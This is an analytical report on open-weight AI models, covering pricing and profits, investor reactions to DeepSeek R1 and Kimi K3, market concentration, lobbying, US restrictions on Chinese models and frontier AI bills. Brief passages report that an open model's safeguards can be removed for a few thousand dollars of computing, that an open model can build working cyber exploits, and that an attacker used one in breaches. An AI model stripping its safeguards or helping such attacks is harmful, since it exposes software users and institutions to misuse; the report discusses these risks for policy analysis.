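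Patience argued that open-weight models can hold down what closed labs charge without winning much of the market themselves. The owner of a closed model can charge only the price of the best free alternative plus whatever the difference is worth to the customer. The price data support this only in part. The average price on Vercel's gateway fell by 13.6% in July, but Vercel found that it would have stayed about the same if customers had not shifted to cheaper models. Among Ramp's customers, the most expensive models' share of spending rose from 67.7% to 69.5% in October.

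### How investors reacted to R1 and K3

Share prices are another test, because they reflect what investors expect companies to earn. Taboga compared share prices in the days around the releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3.

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
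| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | no data | −35.1% |

Taboga interprets the market's reaction to R1 as a response to news about costs. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. If a model that good was so cheap to train and run, AI companies might need far fewer chips. In fact they bought more. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, as cheaper tokens encouraged use and newer models used more tokens on each task.

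Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. But K3 used so many tokens that running Artificial Analysis's full set of tests on it cost $2,437, only 29% less than with Sol. Taboga interpreted K3 as adding one more supplier at an existing price, which hurt companies that sold similar models and had little else to sell. One such company was Zhipu, which had owned the top-scoring open-weight model until then. Alibaba also develops models but has other large businesses, and its shares hardly moved.

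Taboga warned that none of these figures isolates the effect of the releases. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods. In July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip companies, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. There are also no share prices for Zhipu and MiniMax from January 2025, so nobody can tell whether R1 would have hit them just as hard.

### Where the profits go

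The explanation is complementary assets, the things a company needs besides a model to sell a service. A customer who pays for a coding assistant also gets the software that prompts the model and handles its mistakes, connections to other tools, access to current information, enough computing capacity for quick answers, and a contract with someone to hold responsible. Publishing the weights gives rivals none of this. Within days of releasing K3, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers for a while because demand exceeded its computing capacity.

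Suppose a company charges $10 for a coding service, pays $6 to the owner of the model it uses, and keeps $4. If replacing that model with a free one cuts the $6 cost to $1, the company can lower its price to $7, keep $6, and attract more customers. Total profits may grow, but they move from the model's owner to whoever controls the part that is still scarce.

Taboga pointed to open-source software as a precedent. Free web-server programs helped build the commercial internet, which created demand for proprietary databases and later for cloud computing. Amazon built a business on running free software that others had written. The companies that lost were those whose main product now had a free substitute. Sernau had made the same point when he advised Google to give models away and own the ecosystem around them.

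The protection isn't permanent. Lindy, a start-up, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Competitors can also build their own tools and data centres, so profits could move again.

Grogan (2026) went further in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, arguing in March that large general-purpose models had already become a commodity. Pretraining uses mostly public text, the best methods are in published papers, and each new generation costs more but gains less over free rivals. Grogan attributed much of the apparent moat to financing. Amazon and Microsoft invested in AI labs that spent the money on their investors' cloud services, which made very expensive training look necessary and valuable. Grogan expected companies that build applications to replace those that develop models.

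His main example is weaker than he suggests. He compared R1's reported training cost of under $6 million with a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that training a frontier model would cost $5–10 billion by 2025 or 2026. But R1 matched an existing OpenAI model, while the forecast was about more capable future models. Anthropic's revenue growth since then also counts against his conclusion. Its quarterly revenue rose from about $4.7 billion at the start of 2026 to $16.8 billion by the third quarter.

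Grogan and Taboga agree that value is moving from models to what surrounds them, but they differ on who will own it. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, so they could collect much of the value even if models became interchangeable. They would then depend on customers preferring their agents to a rival's tool running a free model.

### What the companies chose to release

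Google followed part of Sernau's advice. It kept its main Gemini models closed but released the weights of Gemma, a family of smaller models built from the same research. Sernau had proposed much the same for small versions of ULM. In August 2026 the venture capitalist Bill Gurley again urged Google to embrace open models. Google has also moved towards owning what surrounds the model. In October it launched an agent that chooses between Gemini and Anthropic's Claude for each job, which Patience saw as a way to win customers without first having the best model.

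Meta, which Sernau had called the one clear winner, released several more generations of Llama openly. Training the largest version of Llama 3.1 cost an estimated $170 million. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. By October it had settled on releasing both kinds. It launched the closed Muse Wonder, its most capable model, and three days later published the 816 billion weights of Muse Spark Open. Patience noted that Meta makes no money directly from either and has no cloud business or corporate sales force to sell Muse Wonder through. Its free model may also satisfy many of the customers it would need. Outsiders' improvements can still help Meta's products, as Sernau said, but Meta evidently no longer considers that reason enough to give away its best model.

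In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a family of open-weight reasoning models that can run on home graphics cards, but it continued to sell its stronger models. Giving models away is an easier choice for Nvidia, because it sells chips that people use to run them. It publishes the weights of its Nemotron models and, in some cases, the training data.

Some Chinese companies have become more selective about which models they release openly. Alibaba and Zhipu both kept some of their 2026 models closed. One likely reason is that once a model's weights are public, other companies can sell access to it without having paid to train it, as the many hosts of DeepSeek-V3 did. Alibaba can earn some of the money back by renting out computing power, but Zhipu depends much more on selling the model itself. Even a short delay helps, because nobody else can sell the model until the weights are out. Moonshot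 held back those of Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days.

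## Do open weights prevent the concentration of power over AI?

People have drawn four policy arguments from Sernau's thesis: that AI companies cannot become monopolies, that they want regulation because nothing else protects them, that nobody can control a model once it is public, and that free models stop a few companies from gaining too much power. Open weights make customers and smaller companies less dependent on the owners of closed models, but they do much less to spread control over the training of the next frontier model.

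### Is the market easy to enter?

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. They disagreed with the memo, which they called a fulcrum of the public discussion about whether Google and OpenAI could keep rivals out. If the two companies could not, competition authorities would have little to worry about.

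This follows from the costs. Training is very expensive, while running the finished model for one more customer is cheap:

average cost = F / Q + c

F is the cost of training, Q the amount of text sold, and c the cost of producing each unit of it. Suppose training costs $1 billion and a million tokens cost $1 to produce. A company that sells 100 trillion tokens has an average cost of $11 per million. One that sells ten times as many has an average cost of $2. A newcomer also has to pay for training, but starts with few customers. Vipra and Korinek also pointed to shortages of chips, data and skilled staff, and the advantages of being first. They expected intense competition behind the frontier.

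Open weights remove the fixed cost of training, F, for a company that only wants to host a model, which is why so many companies could sell access to DeepSeek-V3. A company that wants to train a better model still has to pay F. Sernau's examples of cheap entry were nearly all fine-tuning projects, so they provide little evidence about the frontier. Three companies were competing closely at the frontier in late 2026. This is not a monopoly, but it is consistent with Vipra and Korinek's analysis, which allowed for a small number of leading producers.

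They also saw that Sernau's own advice pointed towards concentration. He had told Google to own the open-source ecosystem, and they warned that established companies had good reason to strengthen their position by dominating it. They wanted regulators to watch for predatory pricing and for model developers taking over the markets their customers compete in. They thought the most advanced models might need regulating like public utilities.

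### Regulation as a substitute for a moat

A company without a moat might ask the government for regulation that keeps competitors out. The investor Marc Andreessen made this argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), a month after the memo leaked. He compared campaigners for AI regulation to the supporters of Prohibition, some of whom sincerely opposed alcohol while others were bootleggers who profited from the ban. He said the bootleggers in AI were executives who wanted protection from start-ups and open source. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, made a similar accusation that October.

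The evidence from 2023 was mixed. In May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate to license the most capable models, which would make entry more expensive, but he said he did not want to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects. In June, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act, which is hard to explain if the company simply wanted more regulation.

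The accusation returned in July 2026, when David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed labs wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) quotes him and cites an unnamed source close to the administration, who said that leading labs or their allies proposed a ban on open-source models every three to five months. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, a summary of reporting by The New York Times, OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, thought the dispute was mostly about money and market power.

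This is better evidence of lobbying than anything from 2023, but it concerns Chinese models more than open weights in general. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models as such. OpenAI told The New York Times that open and closed models both had a role, and that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that open models might present a higher risk but suggested testing all powerful models.

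Lobbying doesn't show that a company lacks a moat either, since a company with a large advantage also wants to protect it. A self-interested proposal can still be a good one. Government security agencies had their own worries about these models, and the companies that lobbied against restrictions had just as much money at stake.

### Can anyone control a model after its release?

Sernau thought companies couldn't really control how people use models, because people could always choose a free one. The owner of a closed model can ban a user, add a safeguard or withdraw the model, but publishing the weights means giving up these powers over the copies. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, said that removing an open-weight model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

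*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) cites the memo but reaches a different conclusion about policy. If nobody can undo a release, the decision to release matters more. The paper argues that for some highly capable models, the risks of release could soon outweigh the benefits, which it identifies as outside scrutiny, faster progress and wider control. It suggests that developers could get some of these benefits in other ways, such as releasing a model in stages or giving selected researchers deeper access to it.

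Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, replied that only the added, or marginal, risk should count:

added risk = expected harm with the weights public − expected harm without them

The second term includes what people can already do with search engines, existing software and closed models. Defences matter too, because a model that finds security flaws can also help fix them. Kapoor and colleagues found that most studies of misuse did not measure this difference. They considered the added risk clear for non-consensual sexual images of real people, but found little evidence of it for automated hacking.

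The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Seger and colleagues were mostly concerned with future models. By 2026 such models had begun to arrive. In September, the House Homeland Security Committee cited an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits (working attacks on software flaws) about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been too dangerous for general release. If the comparison is right, Zhipu gave attackers a capability they could not easily get elsewhere, which is the kind of risk Kapoor and colleagues wanted to count.

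Actual attacks are harder to interpret. The committee reported that an attacker who breached several large South Korean financial institutions that autumn had used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. That doesn't show the attacks would have failed without it. By contrast, the Boko Haram militants in Semafor's example were planning attacks mostly with closed AI.

If each developer applies the marginal standard by comparing its new model only with the best one already available, every release may look harmless even though ten together add a lot of risk. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would avoid this, but a country that imposed one alone would restrict its own developers while its citizens could still download foreign models.

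How well a government can control open weights depends on what it wants to achieve. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, a US ban on downloadable weights could be nearly impossible to enforce. It would be least effective against criminals, who would ignore it. But banks and government contractors have auditors and something to lose, so a ban could still reduce their reliance on Chinese suppliers.

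Some proposals avoid an all-or-nothing choice. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiers of release based on demonstrated safety and the risk in context. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) suggests testing all models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and keeping any that fail off the market. Such a rule would bind companies selling access to a model, but not someone who had already downloaded it.

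### The open letter of July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within days the Trump administration was again considering restrictions on Chinese models. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and "Entity List designations" would be options, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). American companies need a licence to export certain technology to foreign organisations on the Entity List.

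On 24 July, 25 companies and other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights let organisations use advanced models without training their own, control their data and avoid being locked into one supplier. They said competition would keep the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". They admitted that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to use targeted laws and contracts to deal with unlawful extraction from closed ones.

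The letter did not mention China. This made it easier to sign, but it left out the main difficulty, which was that the best open-weight models were Chinese. Someone could agree with the whole letter and still support sanctions on Moonshot, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models.

The letter's first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the French company Mistral and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promoted the letter in his first post on X, which drew more than 11 million views. Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that the three most prominent absentees, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had the most to gain from a crackdown.

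That contrast did not last, because OpenAI had signed by the next day, as TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported. The final list on Microsoft's website also includes Google, Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic. More than 270 organisations had signed when Microsoft stopped adding names. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) read the letter as an attempt to prevent a government ban or limits on open weights. Signing required little of OpenAI and Google, since it did not commit them to publishing any weights.

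Most of the original signatories had a commercial reason to want open models. Nvidia and Dell sell the machines that run them, Microsoft rents out computing power, Hugging Face distributes models, and companies such as Replit and Perplexity build products on them. Nvidia had also invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, another original signatory, which released its first open-weight model in October. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, observed that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. That is true only of models they developed themselves, since Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's. DoorDash, which signed later, was one of three companies that the House committees questioned about their use of Chinese models.

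### What became of the restrictions

Administration officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation had stopped four earlier attempts in 2025, according to Axios. In June 2026 a panel of several agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). After the protests in July, it shelved the new proposals too. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had still not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. Instead, it restricted access to computing power in November (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

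| Measure | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Official advisory on the threat from Chinese labs | 2025 | stopped |
| Order making US hosts of Chinese models guarantee security and accept liability | 2025 | stopped |
| Supply-chain rules against Chinese open models | summer 2025 | stopped |
| Adding Chinese AI labs to the Entity List | 2025, June and July 2026 | stopped in 2025, then postponed |
| Sanctions, and a ban on US cloud companies dealing with the developers | July 2026 | shelved |
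| China FIREWALL Act, a ban on federal use of Chinese models and software built on them | October 2026 | bill introduced |
| Ban on Defense Department use, including models derived from Chinese ones | October 2026 | part of the Senate's draft defence bill |
| Rule on remote access to advanced chips | November 2026 | in force |

The letter probably helped, but it was not the only reason for the retreat. Xi Jinping, China's leader, was due to visit in September, and industry officials had not expected any tough measures before then.

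Putting a company on the Entity List may also have less effect than either side assumed. Axios reported that a listing would effectively cut off American access to the company's models, but Zhipu was already on the list when its GLM 5.2 won a noticeable share of customers' spending on Vercel's gateway. The list mainly restricts what Americans can send to a company, and they can download published weights without sending the developer anything.

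The bills on government purchasing could have wider effects. A software company that builds on a Chinese model could lose its federal customers, so it might avoid such models altogether. But these models would be difficult to trace, because a model can be fine-tuned and renamed several times before it ends up in a product. The House committees' recommendations in November included building an American alternative and finding out which models are in use.

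### Who has power when the weights are free?

Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) gave the main academic reply to the claim that openness spreads power, in the Nature article *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They accepted that open models can make AI more transparent and easier to reuse and extend, but argued that developing and selling AI also takes computing power, data, labour, software tools and access to customers, which remain concentrated in a few large companies. Those companies can also gain from openness, because outsiders improve tools that fit their products. The signatories of the July letter partly conceded the point about concentration when they asked the government to expand access to computing power and invest in shared training data.

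Use of open models is very uneven as well. In *The AI Community Building the Future?*, Osborne, Ding and Kirk (2024) studied about 348,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Over 70% had never been downloaded, and 1% accounted for 99% of downloads. Of the developers working on models, 89% had no collaborators. A handful of companies had made most of the models widely used in applications on the site.

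These figures don't fit Sernau's picture of a large community whose members build on each other's work. They are weaker evidence that power is concentrated, because the developer of a popular model cannot stop anyone from switching to another. A few developers lead at any one time, but their position is not secure. Meta's Llama dominated open models in early 2024, and Chinese developers had overtaken it by 2026.

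Open weights give users control over the models they already have, but not over future ones. A company that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it whatever Moonshot later charges and whatever Washington or Beijing decides. Safety researchers worry that releasing weights is irreversible, but that irreversibility protects this user. The company cannot, however, make Moonshot publish a successor. Lawfare reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI that would cover open-weight models, and the House Homeland Security Committee noted that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

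The committee also quoted researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". This resembles Sernau's advice to Google, applied to a country. Free weights weaken the owners of closed models, but customers may come to depend on whoever releases the next free model. How serious this is depends on how many developers, in how many countries, keep publishing strong models.

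### What a few months are worth

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills, according to Semafor. The House committees warned a few months later that it was no longer safe to assume a six-month gap. Their example, the five months between Mythos Preview and Zhipu's model, falls within the institute's range.

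Such a delay helps defenders because a closed developer can give its new model to software makers first, so they can find and fix flaws before attackers have a model that can find them too. This only works if the fixes reach users in time. With a delay of five months, an organisation that updates its systems every three months should be protected against the flaws found early, but one that updates once a year may not be. The delay also helps only if the closed model's safeguards hold.

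A lead of several months could give a developer a dangerous amount of power if AI greatly speeds up AI research. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and its models triple the speed of its research. Over the next six months it makes 18 months' worth of progress at the old pace while its followers make six, so the gap grows from six months' worth of progress to 18. If the followers then speed up threefold as well, they are still six months behind by the calendar, but the gap in ability is three times as large as it was at the start.

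Open weights would limit this advantage but not remove it. Followers would have strong research assistants of their own, but they would still need chips to run those assistants and test their ideas. Open weights would also give the same help to anyone who wanted to develop dangerous systems without oversight. People who mainly fear misuse therefore have reason to want a longer lag, while those more worried about a single dominant company or government have reason to want a shorter one.

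### Open weights and the frontier AI bills

Three proposals before Congress in December 2026 would regulate frontier models, whoever owns them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them and mentions no separate rules for open weights. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, and the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

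General rules like these would still affect open models differently. A regulator can order a company to switch off a closed model after discovering a problem, but can only stop an open one before anybody downloads it. Approval before release therefore matters much more for open weights. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Courts might have to decide who is responsible when someone else has altered the weights. If they held the original developer responsible, publishing weights could become too risky for a small company.

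The formal system is currently voluntary. An executive order of 2 June directed agencies to develop a process through which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. The order did not authorise mandatory licensing, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Hashim and colleagues nevertheless think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

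The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the leader's advantage. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of their development. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. That is more than twice the longest lag in the British estimate, so by then the cyber capabilities of today's best closed models would probably be freely available. American approval rules would also do little to stop a Chinese developer from publishing its weights at home.
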